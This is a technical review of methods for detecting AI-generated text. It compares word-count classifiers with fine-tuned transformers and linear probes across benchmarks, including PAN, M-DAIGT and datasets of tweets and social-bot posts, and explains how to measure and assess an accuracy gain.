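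They compared two sets of features. The first was StyloMetrix, a library with 195 measures of grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. The second had 3,000 frequencies of words in dictionary form, parts of speech, grammatical relations and word forms, including sequences of up to three words or parts of speech. The classifier was LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. No topic appeared in both training and test, and guessing would score 50%. These are the accuracies at separating Wikipedia from each generator:

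| Generator | Average length (words and punctuation) | StyloMetrix | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 223 | 97% | 99% |
| GPT-4 | 218 | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 152 | 99% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 249 | 95% | 99% |
| Orca | 144 | 99% | 100% |
| Falcon | 152 | 98% | 100% |

The three generators with the shortest texts were also the easiest to detect, and some StyloMetrix features depend on the number of words, so length may have made those texts easier to detect. Length can't explain much of the result for Llama 3, whose texts were about as long as Wikipedia's. The features that mattered most were partly specific to encyclopedias. Wikipedia had more dates and proper names, while GPT-4 overused "significant", "notable" and "despite". Przystalski and colleagues also left punctuation out of the frequency features, because in early tests it mainly reflected how they had cleaned the Wikipedia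 texts.

The same method failed on mixed genres when Przystalski and colleagues tried it on AuTexTification, a benchmark with tweets, how-to articles and legal documents for training and reviews and news for testing. The macro-F1 was 0.48 with StyloMetrix and 0.54 with frequencies, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The benchmark's logistic regression baseline scored 0.66 and the best entry 0.81. Adding style features to a word-count baseline is therefore useful, but replacing the word counts with them is risky.

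### How close simple classifiers come to transformers

The M-DAIGT contest of 2025 had one task on news articles and another on academic abstracts, each with 10,000 training texts and 2,000 test texts. Zain, Farooqui and Rafi (2025), in *A Multi-Strategy Approach for AI-Generated Text Detection*, ran a TF-IDF classifier with a linear SVM beside RoBERTa on both:

| Task | TF-IDF with SVM | RoBERTa | Gain |
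|---|---|---|---|
| News | 97.90% | about 99.9% | 2.0 points |
| Abstracts | 99.85% | 100% | 0.15 points |

Zain and colleagues report 99.99% accuracy for RoBERTa on news, but a single error in 2,000 test texts would lower accuracy to 99.95%. Their other figures imply that RoBERTa wrongly flagged two human texts and missed no machine text, for an accuracy of 99.9%. The SVM made 42 errors on the same task, so a gain of two points can mean that the transformer removes about 95% of the baseline's errors, which would matter a great deal to the people wrongly flagged.

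The baseline could probably have done better, since it counted only 5,000 sequences of two or three words. It still made only three errors on 2,000 abstracts, which suggests that the two classes differ in some obvious way. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, similarly suspects that superficial features of the datasets explain why BERT-tiny, a very small transformer, reached an AUC of 0.967 on one large detection benchmark and 0.99 on another. Datasets this easy can't show whether a transformer is better at harder detection tasks.

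PAN, a yearly series of contests in text forensics, sets a harder test. Its 2025 task used essays, news and fiction, mostly several hundred words long, and told the generators to imitate a particular human author's style. Some test texts were also disguised, for instance by asking the generator to write like a seven-year-old. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, ranked 24 teams by the mean of five measures, including AUC and F1. Their baseline was a linear SVM on the top 1,000 sequences of one to four terms, weighted by TF-IDF. The table compares it with some of the entries:

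| System | Mean score | AUC | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned (winner) | 0.989 | 0.995 | 98.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen and ModernBERT combined (3rd) | 0.928 | 0.962 | 88.0% | 0.5% |
| TF-IDF baseline | 0.922 | 0.963 | 90.7% | 10.6% |
| Style and frequency features, LightGBM (15th) | 0.897 | 0.904 | 85.0% | 12.4% |
| Larson's small SVM (20th) | 0.885 | 0.830 | 88.4% | 23.4% |
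| RoBERTa, fine-tuned (21st) | 0.870 | 0.864 | 100% | 100% |
| Binoculars (second baseline) | 0.863 | 0.827 | 82.7% | 26.3% |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned (24th) | 0.751 | 0.734 | 70.2% | 15.7% |

Bevendorff and colleagues count eight teams above the TF-IDF baseline, but the eighth has the same figures as the baseline in every column, so only seven clearly beat it. At least five of the 16 teams below the baseline used fine-tuned transformers. By AUC, only the winner scored higher than the baseline.

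The mean score, however, can make weak systems look good. The RoBERTa entry flagged every human text and still scored 0.870, partly because most of the test texts were machine-written. The mean also hides the baseline's main weakness, which is false positives. The baseline scored almost the same as the third-placed team but flagged about 20 times as many human texts. Its AUC is just as high, so much of that difference may come from the two systems' different thresholds.

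The winning team used a transformer with 14 billion parameters, disguised some training texts by replacing letters with lookalikes, and chose its final version by testing on outside datasets. Its lead of 0.067 over the baseline reflects all of these choices, not only the switch from word counts to a transformer.

The baseline's score also depends on which dataset PAN used. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) reports a mean of 0.978 on the validation set and 0.922 on the test set, which included texts from additional sources and texts disguised in new ways. Comparing a transformer's test score with the baseline's validation score would make the baseline look much stronger than it was.

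A similar classifier had already done well a year earlier, in an easier version of the task. In PAN's 2024 contest, systems had to pick out the human text from a pair in which a machine had written the other. Przystalski and colleagues note that an SVM on TF-IDF features came third, ahead of every neural baseline, mostly because attempts to disguise the machine text had little effect on it.

PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) keeps the same TF-IDF baseline but uses a new test set. Condrey's entry, which combined an SVM on word and character counts with style features and a DeBERTa transformer, placed seventh with a mean of 0.887. Thorat came second with 0.974. Thorat's scores also varied with the choice of transformer. Trained on the same texts, ModernBERT scored 0.96 and DeBERTa 0.882, a wider gap than the one between the winner and the word-count baseline in 2025.

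The data science competition site Kaggle held a detection contest in 2023–24 that made it hard to benefit from memorising topics. According to *Detect AI Generated(Kaggle竞赛)*, which reproduces the contest's data description, the roughly 10,000 essays answered seven prompts. Two prompts supplied the training set, and the other five supplied the hidden test set. The training set had very few machine essays, so entrants had to find or generate most of their own. The contest scored entries by AUC, and *Kaggle LLM Detect AI Generated Text*, by the team that finished 121st, reports 0.929 with TF-IDF features alone.

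One ready-made detector of this kind is rasbt's *TF-IDF Logistic Regression AI-Text Detector*, which uses logistic regression on word-level TF-IDF values, followed by Platt scaling. The developer reports a cross-validation accuracy of 98.17%. In cross-validation, training and test texts come from the same collection, so the figure doesn't apply to other generators or kinds of text. The developer lists both limitations and adds that short texts may be harder to classify.

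## Training a transformer classifier

A word-count classifier learns all its weights from the labelled texts, while a transformer classifier also draws on its earlier training on ordinary text. The transformer can therefore outscore the word-count classifier for several reasons. Separating those reasons requires comparisons with models that have only some of the transformer's advantages.

### From tokens to a probability

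The BERT detector that Baidya and colleagues trained is a typical transformer classifier. Its tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,522, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer words and misspellings into pieces. The detector drops any text beyond BERT's limit of 512 tokens, which doesn't affect tweets or comments.

The network then looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers, for each token and adds information about the token's position. At this stage the vector for "good" doesn't depend on the words around it. Twelve layers then revise the vectors one after another. In each layer, a calculation called attention mixes information from the whole text into every token's vector. The share that token i takes from token j is

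weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The network computes the short vectors q and k from the tokens' current vectors, using parameters it learned in training. In BERT they have d = 64 numbers each. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, and the sum runs over all tokens in the text. Suppose the text is "The food was not good" and the network is revising "good":

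| | The | food | was | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q · k / √d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 56.4% | 20.7% |

More than half of the information added to the vector for "good" comes from "not", so that vector will differ from the one for "good" in "The food was good". Each layer does this calculation 12 times in parallel with different q and k vectors, then passes every token's vector through the same small neural network.

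The next step, called pooling, produces one vector for the whole text. BERT places a special marker before the first word and uses the marker's final vector to represent the text, since attention lets the marker draw on every token. In models such as Llama, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so researchers often use the last token's vector instead.

A final linear layer multiplies the 768 numbers by weights and adds them up, once for a "human" score and once for a "machine" score. The machine score minus the human score replaces the word-count classifier's sum z, so this is logistic regression on the pooled vector. The penalty, cross-entropy, is also the same. If the machine score is 1.2 and the human score is −0.3, p is 0.82, and the penalty is 0.20 if the text is machine-written and 1.70 if a person wrote it.

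Training starts with random weights in the final layer and pretrained values everywhere else. For each small batch of texts, the software calculates how each parameter affects the penalty, then changes them all slightly to reduce it. Baidya and colleagues used batches of 32, made one pass (or epoch) over the texts, and adjusted all of BERT's roughly 110 million parameters. They set aside a tenth of the training texts and kept the version of the model with the best AUC on that tenth. The learning rate, which controls the size of each change, was 0.00002. Much larger changes could erase what the network had learned in pretraining.

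This method, called full fine-tuning, is hard to beat when the training and test texts are of the same kind. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* compared it with the leading detectors on four benchmarks. On MAGE, a large mixed collection, RoBERTa limited to 512 tokens had an AUC of 0.982, against 0.990 for a transformer that accepts 4,096. On peer reviews written by GPT-4o, RoBERTa detected every machine text at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the specialised detector published with that benchmark detected 63.5%.

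### What word counts leave out

"The dog chased the man" and "The man chased the dog" have the same word counts, and word pairs capture only the order of neighbouring words.

Logistic regression also gives a word the same weight whatever else the text contains. Suppose that people sometimes mix British and American spelling, while a generator always keeps to one:

| Spellings in the text | Written by |
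|---|---|
| colour, theatre | Machine |
| color, theater | Machine |
| colour, theater | Human |
| color, theatre | Human |

Each spelling occurs once in a machine text and once in a human text. If a classifier scores a text by adding the weights of its spellings, the two machine scores have the same sum as the two human scores, whatever the weights. No threshold can therefore separate the machine texts from the human texts by placing both machine scores above it and both human scores below. A transformer can separate them because attention lets the vector for "theatre" depend on how the writer spelled "colour".

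Pretraining adds information that isn't in the labelled texts. BERT's developers hid words in ordinary text and trained the network to fill them in from the words on both sides. This training gives words with similar uses similar vectors. If "delightful" is typical of machine-written reviews in the training set, the classifier will tend to treat "charming" as evidence of machine writing too, even if no labelled text contains it. Fraser and colleagues note that such vectors generally capture aspects of both grammar and meaning.

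A transformer can still use vocabulary alone, however, so a higher score doesn't show that it used word order or context.

### Models between the two

Two intermediate models help separate these advantages. One is a transformer trained from scratch on the labelled texts. The other is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the internal vectors of a pretrained transformer whose parameters stay frozen.

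| Model | Word order and context | Pretraining | What the labelled texts train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | No | No | One weight per word |
| Transformer from scratch | Yes | No | The whole network |
| Linear probe | Yes, as pretraining encoded them | Yes | The linear classifier only |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | The whole network |

Suppose a word-count classifier reaches 75% accuracy, a transformer trained from scratch 76%, a probe on a pretrained transformer 84%, and a fully fine-tuned transformer 86%, all on the same test. Full fine-tuning gains 11 points over word counts. The transformer trained from scratch can use word order and context but gains only one point, so the other ten depend on pretraining. The probe gains eight of those ten without changing the pretrained network. This reasoning holds only if the three transformers have the same design and are trained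 on the same labelled texts.

A transformer trained from scratch may also do badly only because it has too few texts to learn English from. *Cyborg Data* (2025), a paper on automated essay scoring, notes that pretrained models in general need far fewer labelled examples. With enough examples, a model without pretraining can do as well as a pretrained one, as the BiLSTM in *AI Generated Text Detection* did with 85,897 training texts.

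*SENTRA* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. It trained the same transformer with and without pretraining, although the input was token probabilities from other language models instead of the text itself. Pretraining generally raised both the average and the worst AUC across domains. But in one test on generators absent from training, the worst AUC was lower with pretraining (0.880) than without it (0.899).

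*DeBERTa-Sentinel* reaches the opposite conclusion about pretraining, but its comparison can't support that conclusion. Fine-tuning raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 50% to 97.53%, and the paper attributes the improvement to fine-tuning, not to the pretrained representations alone. A pretrained DeBERTa has no final layer trained to tell human from machine text, so before fine-tuning it would score about 50% however much useful information its vectors contained. A linear probe on the same frozen DeBERTa would have tested the claim.

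### Linear probes on a frozen language model

In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on Llama-3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. They ran each text through the model and recorded the last token's vector of 4,096 numbers after every layer. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each vector to 100 numbers. Without using the labels, PCA finds the directions in which the training texts' vectors vary most and keeps only each text's position along them.

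They built two versions of the probe. The first fits a separate logistic regression to each layer and averages the results:

score = (1/L) × Σ (hₗ · vₗ)

L is the number of layers, hₗ is the text's reduced vector at layer l, and vₗ is the vector of that layer's logistic regression weights, rescaled to length 1. The second version joins the reduced vectors from all layers into one long vector and fits a single logistic regression to it.

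The tests used four benchmarks with four subsets each. Every subset supplied 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts, half of them human. Sixteen existing detectors served as rivals, including a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa. For the out-of-domain tests, Quaremba and colleagues trained on one subset and tested on another from the same benchmark. These are the mean AUCs for RoBERTa and the layer-by-layer probe:

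| Benchmark | How its subsets differ | RoBERTa, same subset | Probe, same subset | RoBERTa, other subset | Probe, other subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Kind of text | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.974 |
| MultiSocial (social media) | Language | 0.860 | 0.939 | 0.764 | 0.895 |
| RAID | Generator | 0.966 | 0.988 | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| TSM (Wikipedia) | Writing task | 0.854 | 0.947 | 0.788 | 0.892 |

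On DetectRL, both detectors scored perfectly on texts like those they were trained on, and differed only when tested on other subsets. Quaremba and colleagues report an out-of-domain improvement of 11 AUC points (hundredths of AUC), but that is close to the largest gain on any subset. The gain over the best competing detector on each subset ranges from 0.4 to 11.9 points and averages 5.7. The joint probe did slightly worse, and scored below the best competing detector on news and on Chinese posts.

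The probes came near their best AUC with 10 to 100 labelled texts. The main version of this test used all 1,500 training texts for PCA, which someone with only 100 texts couldn't do. A repeat without PCA showed the same pattern.

RoBERTa needed more texts, and its results varied more from one small sample to another. Its training settings may partly explain this. With batches of 32 and two epochs, training updates the model's weights 94 times on 1,500 texts but only eight times on 100. If Quaremba and colleagues kept those settings for the small samples, RoBERTa was barely trained, and more epochs might have narrowed the gap.

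They also replaced the linear probe with small neural networks of increasing complexity, which can learn curved boundaries between the classes. AUC fell as complexity rose, both inside and outside the training domain. These networks can also learn a nearly flat boundary, so they probably did worse because they fit chance patterns in the training texts.

These results suggest that much of the benefit comes from the pretrained representation. A hundred labelled texts are far too few to teach a classifier how English works, and logistic regression only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The difference between human and machine text must therefore already be present in Llama's vectors in a form that a weighted sum can detect. The classifier is simple, but it depends on an eight-billion-parameter model to produce those vectors. Probes trained on different subsets also had similar weights,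 especially when the subsets came from the same benchmark.

Most of the useful information appears after the first layer. On the Wikipedia benchmark, probes on the first layer alone had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.63, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 for all layers together. The low scores don't show that word choice is uninformative, because after one layer the last token's vector may still mostly describe that token, which is often a full stop.

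Quaremba and colleagues say a linear rule works because the vectors of machine texts vary less, and in fewer directions, than those of human texts. The two classes must also differ in their average position, because no flat boundary can separate two clouds of points well if they have the same centre and differ only in how widely they spread.

The comparison with RoBERTa doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because Llama-3-8B is also about 64 times as large as the standard RoBERTa-base. But size isn't the main reason for the probes' lead. With the much smaller Qwen-0.6B, the probe's mean AUC on the Wikipedia benchmark fell only from 0.947 to 0.928, well above RoBERTa's 0.854. *RepreGuard* (2025), an earlier detector that also uses internal vectors, likewise did almost as well with a smaller model, with an AUC of 0.947 using an eight-billion-parameter Llama and 0.941 using the 2.7-billion-parameter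 phi-2.

The study has two larger gaps. None of the 16 other detectors it tested was a word-count classifier, so it doesn't measure the probes' gain over one. Quaremba and colleagues also didn't fine-tune Llama itself, which would show how much a probe loses by leaving the network unchanged. The probes' advantage may not extend to very short texts, since RoBERTa did slightly better on texts of up to 50 characters.

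### Frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same model

*Unibuc* (Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu, 2026) compares two classifiers based on Qwen3-0.6B from the 2025 PAN contest. On 3,589 validation texts, logistic regression on the model's frozen vectors had an F1 of 0.995, and a fine-tuned version of the model had 0.993. The fine-tuning lasted only half an epoch and updated small matrices added to the network, so a longer run might have done better.

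These validation texts also left little room for improvement, since PAN's word-count baseline already scored 0.978 on the average of the five PAN measures. Logistic regression on the frozen vectors scored 0.996, so the transformer's small gain needed no fine-tuning.

Frozen models also do well on a much larger collection. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) froze 16 language models and trained only a final linear layer on 100 million tokens. The resulting classifiers labelled each token rather than each text, and between 99.3% and 99.6% of the labels were correct. Long texts count for more in this accuracy figure because they contain more tokens. Tweets make up about 18% of the texts in the full collection but only 4% of its tokens, so a detector could fail on most tweets and still score above 95%.

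The 250-abstract comparison shows what happens with few labelled texts. Parimanoharan and Nawarathna (2025), in *Assessing Classical Machine Learning and Transformer-based Approaches for Detecting AI-Generated Research Text*, paired 250 research abstracts published before 2010 with 250 generated by GPT-3.5. They measured accuracy on these data and on a separate test set of 200 texts:

| Classifier | Own data | Separate test set |
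|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts, TF-IDF and parts of speech | 85.57% | 79.54% |
| DistilBERT, frozen | 90% | 90.54% |
| BERT, frozen | 75% | 76.38% |
| BERT with counts of word sequences | 90.66% | 53.26% |
| LSTM | 57% | 45.72% |

The LSTM, a recurrent network like the BiLSTM, did no better than guessing on the separate test set. A few hundred labelled texts were too few to train it, whereas DistilBERT reached 90% with its pretrained layers frozen.

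Freezing a pretrained model doesn't guarantee a good result, though. DistilBERT's developers trained it to imitate BERT, yet on the separate test set DistilBERT scored 11 points above logistic regression and BERT scored three points below it. The layers added on top and the way they were trained probably matter more in this case than the pretrained knowledge. BERT still did poorly with more data, scoring about 58% on 10,000 texts from Kaggle, while DistilBERT scored 88.65%.

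The logistic regression baseline was also weaker than it could have been. Parimanoharan and Nawarathna rescaled every feature to the same spread, which gives rare words large values. A word that occurs once in one of 400 training texts gets a value of about 20, so the classifier can easily memorise that text. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of roughly four to seven percentage points, because there were only 200 test texts.

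Gromadzki and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for training only the added layers, as do Parimanoharan and Nawarathna. Anyone comparing published results should therefore check which parameters were trained.

### Labelled texts and computing time

Full fine-tuning can work with a small dataset. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* fine-tuned the larger version of RoBERTa on 500 human–machine pairs from the MIRAGE benchmark and reached an AUC of 0.976, higher than the specialised detector trained on the same pairs. The probes came near their best performance with at most a tenth as many texts, though the benchmarks differ.

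Training time depends on the model, the hardware and the number of texts. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) gives a typical training time for BERT and RoBERTa, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives one for a two-billion-parameter language model.

| Approach | Source | Graphics card | Training time |
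|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF with logistic regression, 85,897 texts | *AI Generated Text Detection* | None needed | 3.4 minutes |
| BiLSTM from scratch, same texts | *AI Generated Text Detection* | RTX 5080 | 78 minutes |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned, same texts | *AI Generated Text Detection* | RTX 5080 | 159 minutes |
| Probe on Llama-3-8B, 1,500 texts | Quaremba and colleagues | A100 | 1–3 minutes, including testing |
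| Model with 0.28 billion parameters, fine-tuned for two epochs | *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* | One with 16 GB of memory | About 10 minutes, including testing |
| BERT or RoBERTa, fine-tuned for three epochs | *Feature-Augmented Transformers* | RTX 4090 | About 1.5 hours |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on three datasets | *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* | RTX A6000 | 80 hours in total |

A probe trains quickly because the large network processes each text only once and its parameters never change. Classifying new texts with a probe on Llama takes more computation than with RoBERTa-base, because every text must pass through eight billion parameters rather than 125 million. In *AI Generated Text Detection*, DistilBERT took 65 seconds to classify the 13,311 test texts and logistic regression took 0.01 seconds, though the latter time probably excludes counting the words. For a platform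 that checks millions of comments a day, classification time may matter more than training time. A researcher with a few hundred labelled texts has more reason to start with a probe, preferably on a small model such as Qwen-0.6B. Fine-tuning the same model afterwards would show whether the extra training improves the results.

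## Measuring the gain on tweets and other short passages

Many of the comparisons so far used passages of a hundred words or more. Fewer studies directly compare simple classifiers with transformers on tweets, comments and short reviews, and one of the most detailed is from 2020. Its text generators are long out of date, but its figures are complete enough to show how to analyse an accuracy gain.

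### Tweets by bots and the people they imitated

Fagni, Falchi and colleagues (2020), in *TweepFake*, collected 25,572 real tweets, half from 23 bots and half from the 17 people those bots imitated, which kept the subjects of the two classes similar. Some bots ran on GPT-2. Others used recurrent networks or Markov chains, which choose each word by looking only at the one before it. Fagni and colleagues trained 13 classifiers, including these eight:

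| Classifier | Accuracy | Bot tweets flagged | Human tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, logistic regression | 80.4% | 85.9% | 25.1% |
| Word counts, SVM | 81.1% | 86.9% | 24.6% |
| Frozen BERT, logistic regression | 83.5% | 85.1% | 18.0% |
| Frozen BERT, SVM | 84.2% | 86.7% | 18.2% |
| Character-level recurrent network | 83.0% | 91.6% | 25.7% |
| Character-level convolutional network | 85.1% | 90.8% | 20.6% |
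| BERT, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 90.1% | 11.8% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.6% | 90.2% | 11.0% |

RoBERTa's gain over the better word-count classifier is 8.5 points. The size of a gain is easier to judge as a share of the baseline's errors:

error reduction = gain / (100% − baseline accuracy) = 8.5 / 18.9 = 45%

RoBERTa therefore made a little over half as many errors as the SVM. The gain on the M-DAIGT news articles was smaller, at two points, but it removed a far larger share of the errors.

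About four-fifths of RoBERTa's gain over the SVM on tweets comes from wrongly flagging fewer human tweets. The test set had about 2,560 tweets, half of them human. The SVM wrongly flagged about 315 human tweets and RoBERTa about 141, a difference of 174. The SVM missed about 168 bot tweets and RoBERTa about 125, a difference of 43. This split depends partly on the SVM's threshold, which favoured the label "bot".

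The intermediate models help break down the gain. Replacing word counts with frozen BERT vectors, with an SVM still as the final classifier, added 3.1 points, and fine-tuning BERT added another 4.9. The character-level convolutional network, which learns to recognise short strings of characters, had no pretraining but still beat the word-count SVM by four points, nearly half of RoBERTa's gain. Spelling, punctuation and other details below the word level may therefore matter a good deal in tweets.

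The word-count classifiers had little access to such details. Fagni and colleagues gave them only the 25,000 most frequent tokens and deleted every hashtag, a step they don't mention for the other classifiers. A baseline that also counted character sequences might have narrowed the gap. However, the researchers tuned the word-count classifiers on validation tweets and left the neural networks mostly at default settings, which favours the word-count classifiers.

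All 13 classifiers had trouble with the GPT-2 tweets, which made up 30% of the bot tweets in the test set. The character-level recurrent network beat every fine-tuned transformer on these tweets. Fagni and colleagues suggest that recurrent networks may keep a slight advantage at modelling sequence in short texts. A simpler explanation is that this network labelled more tweets as bots in general, since it also flagged 25.7% of human tweets, compared with 11.0% for RoBERTa. Accuracy on a set of only bot tweets equals the true-positive rate, so a classifier with a low threshold has an advantage. AUCs for GPT-2 tweets against human tweets would show which explanation is right.

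### The uncertainty of a gain

Another sample of tweets would have produced a somewhat different gain. When both classifiers judge the same texts, the gain depends only on the texts where one is right and the other wrong. Let n be the number of test texts, b the number that only the transformer labels correctly, and c the number that only the baseline labels correctly. Then

gain = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

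and a 95% range for the gain runs from 1.96 standard errors below it to 1.96 above.

The published accuracies for the tweets fix b − c at about 218 but leave b and c open. Suppose that c is 80:

| | RoBERTa right | RoBERTa wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SVM right | 1,996 | 80 |
| SVM wrong | 298 | 186 |

The standard error is then √(378 − 218² / 2,560) / 2,560, or 0.74 percentage points, and the 95% range is 8.5 ± 1.5 points.

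The two accuracies and the number of texts limit how wide the range can be, even when c is unknown. RoBERTa made about 266 errors, so c must lie between 0 and 266. The margin is 1.1 points if c is 0 and 2.1 if c is 266, so the widest possible range is 6.4 to 10.6 points. This bound is useful for judging published comparisons, which rarely include b and c. A researcher who has both classifiers' verdicts can usually narrow the range by counting the disagreements, because classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult texts.

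The formula works for accuracy but not for AUC or F1. For those, the usual method is a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw n texts at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some texts appear several times and others not at all.
2. Score both classifiers on this new set and record the difference.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded differences as the range.

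Both classifiers must be scored on the same draw each time. Otherwise the range includes variation that affects both classifiers equally and so doesn't change the gain.

Related texts should stay together in the draw. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) use a dataset with four versions of each disaster post, so they draw whole groups of four. Over 2,000 draws, Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was 0.096 higher with one pair of language models than with another (95% range 0.086 to 0.107). The better pair still reached an AUC of only 0.517, so a statistically clear difference can be of no practical use.

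The 2020 tweets are naturally grouped by account, since a bot's tweets resemble each other and five of the 23 bots wrote 65% of the bot tweets. The range of 8.5 ± 1.5 points covers only the chance variation from drawing more tweets from the same 40 accounts. A range that also applied to new bots would require sampling whole accounts and would probably be much wider.

Neither method accounts for randomness in training. Fine-tuning the same transformer with a different random seed gives a slightly different classifier, so it is worth training several times and reporting the spread in accuracy.

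### A larger gap in 2023

Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2023), in *How well can machine-generated texts be identified*, reported a much larger difference on tweets. They trained GPT-2 and several other open models further on real tweets from early 2020, then used them to generate new tweets. They compared BERT, a transformer classifier, with a simple classifier, Naive Bayes on word counts. Naive Bayes estimates how often each word occurs in human and in machine tweets, then multiplies the probabilities as if words occurred independently.

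| | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the generated sets | 10,000 tweets | 100,000 tweets |
| Temperature | 0.8 to 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Decoding strategies | Five, from greedy decoding to untruncated sampling | Top-k, k = 50 |
| Measure | Accuracy | F1 |
| Result | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.929 to 0.952 |

Subtracting one result from the other gives a gain of 13 to 35 points, but the two columns differ in several ways besides architecture.

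The difference in measures matters least. If the classes are equally common, a true-positive rate of t and a false-positive rate of f give

F1 = 2t / (1 + t + f)

If half the texts are machine-written, an F1 of 0.929 means an accuracy between 92.4% (when the detector flags every machine-written text) and 93.4% (when it flags no human-written text). An F1 of 0.952 means an accuracy of about 95%. At lower scores the two measures can differ widely. For example, flagging every text gives an F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of 50%.

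The amount of training data is a more serious problem. Schneider and colleagues found that Naive Bayes improved with more training tweets, though the gains diminished somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000. But most of the reported Naive Bayes results come from sets of 10,000, a tenth of the number used for BERT.

Sampling also affects the comparison. Naive Bayes scored lowest on text sampled without truncation and at high temperatures. BERT wasn't tested under those conditions, because Schneider and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding to train under many settings. At temperature 1.0 with top-k sampling, and with ten times the data, Naive Bayes would probably have scored near or above the top of its range. In a fair comparison, the gain is therefore likely to be closer to 13 points than to 35, and a better baseline than Naive Bayes might reduce it further.

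To isolate the classifier's effect, a researcher would train Naive Bayes, logistic regression and BERT on the same 100,000 tweets from one generator at one setting, then repeat the comparison at other settings. Schneider and colleagues warn that BERT may have fitted one generation method and could do poorly on others.

### Posts and replies from current models

Comparisons published in 2026 use stronger generators, and their results range from large gains to losses.

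Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, found a large gain. They took 73,521 messages from Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages and had two language models write replacements. They gave the models the discussion thread and a description of the user, and for half of the replacements they added five similar conversations from that user's past. They instructed the models to imitate the user and match the length of the original message. No user appeared in both the training and test sets.

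The simple classifier used boosted decision trees to combine measured traits of the writing. The best transformer was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. The table gives the AUC of each, and its last column shows the error reduction, which is the proportion by which the transformer lowered 1 − AUC, the share of pairs of human and machine texts ranked in the wrong order.

| Test texts | Style features | XLM-RoBERTa | Gain | Wrongly ordered pairs removed |
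|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 0.858 | 0.969 | 0.111 | 78% |
| 50 to 150 characters | 0.854 | 0.976 | 0.122 | 84% |
| English only | 0.909 | 0.978 | 0.069 | 76% |
| Generator with 8 billion parameters | 0.901 | 0.978 | 0.077 | 78% |
| Generator with 235 billion parameters | 0.817 | 0.961 | 0.144 | 79% |
| Without the user's past conversations | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.085 | 86% |
| With the user's past conversations | 0.817 | 0.953 | 0.136 | 74% |
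| Real bot tweets from another dataset | 0.602 | 0.714 | 0.112 | 28% |

The transformer's gain over the baseline nearly doubled from the smaller generator to the larger one because the baseline made more errors on the larger generator's text. The transformer removed almost the same share of wrongly ordered pairs in both cases, so the larger gain does not by itself show that transformers matter more as generators improve. When the generator was given the user's past conversations, the gain rose but the share removed fell.

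The last row shows the opposite problem. Both classifiers did badly on tweets from bots that had given themselves away on Twitter. The gain was about the same as on the main test set, but the transformer corrected only 28% of the wrongly ordered pairs. Sampling error can't explain this gain. The margins of error are 0.012 for the style classifier and 0.010 for XLM-RoBERTa, so the margin for their difference is at most 0.022, however much their errors overlap. The three transformers that Trokhymovych and colleagues fine-tuned scored between 0.714 and 0.722 on these tweets, which is too close to rank them without a paired comparison.

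The baseline did not use word counts, so the gain over a good word-count classifier could be smaller. The lower figure for English suggests that the style features suit English better than some other languages. Some crude differences also remained in the data. Links appeared in 4.2% of the human messages and 0.6% of the machine ones, and the human messages were 20 characters longer on average.

Crude differences of this kind can reverse a gain. Zhou and Zhan started from 3,000 human posts about disasters, averaging 15 words. They had a language model lightly proofread each post, write a new one from the same facts, and then add an emotional phrase to the new post. The original and proofread posts count as human, and the new posts, with and without the emotional phrase, count as machine. Their transformer classifier was a linear probe on a frozen social media detector. Their simple classifier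 used only seven surface features: whether a post had a retweet marker, a user mention, a hashtag, a link or a long dash, and its length in words and in characters.

| Test | Surface features, AUC | Probe, AUC | Gain | Probe after cleaning, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human posts against factual machine posts | 0.784 | 0.733 | −0.051 | 0.594 |
| All four versions | 0.733 | 0.817 | 0.084 | 0.735 |

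Processing had left a bare retweet marker in 10.8% of the machine posts and none of the human ones. Mentions of other users appeared in 42.8% of the original human posts but only 6.1% of the factual machine posts. A classifier could do well by detecting these markers. After Zhou and Zhan removed the markers from all posts and trained a new probe, the AUC on the factual posts fell to 0.594, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

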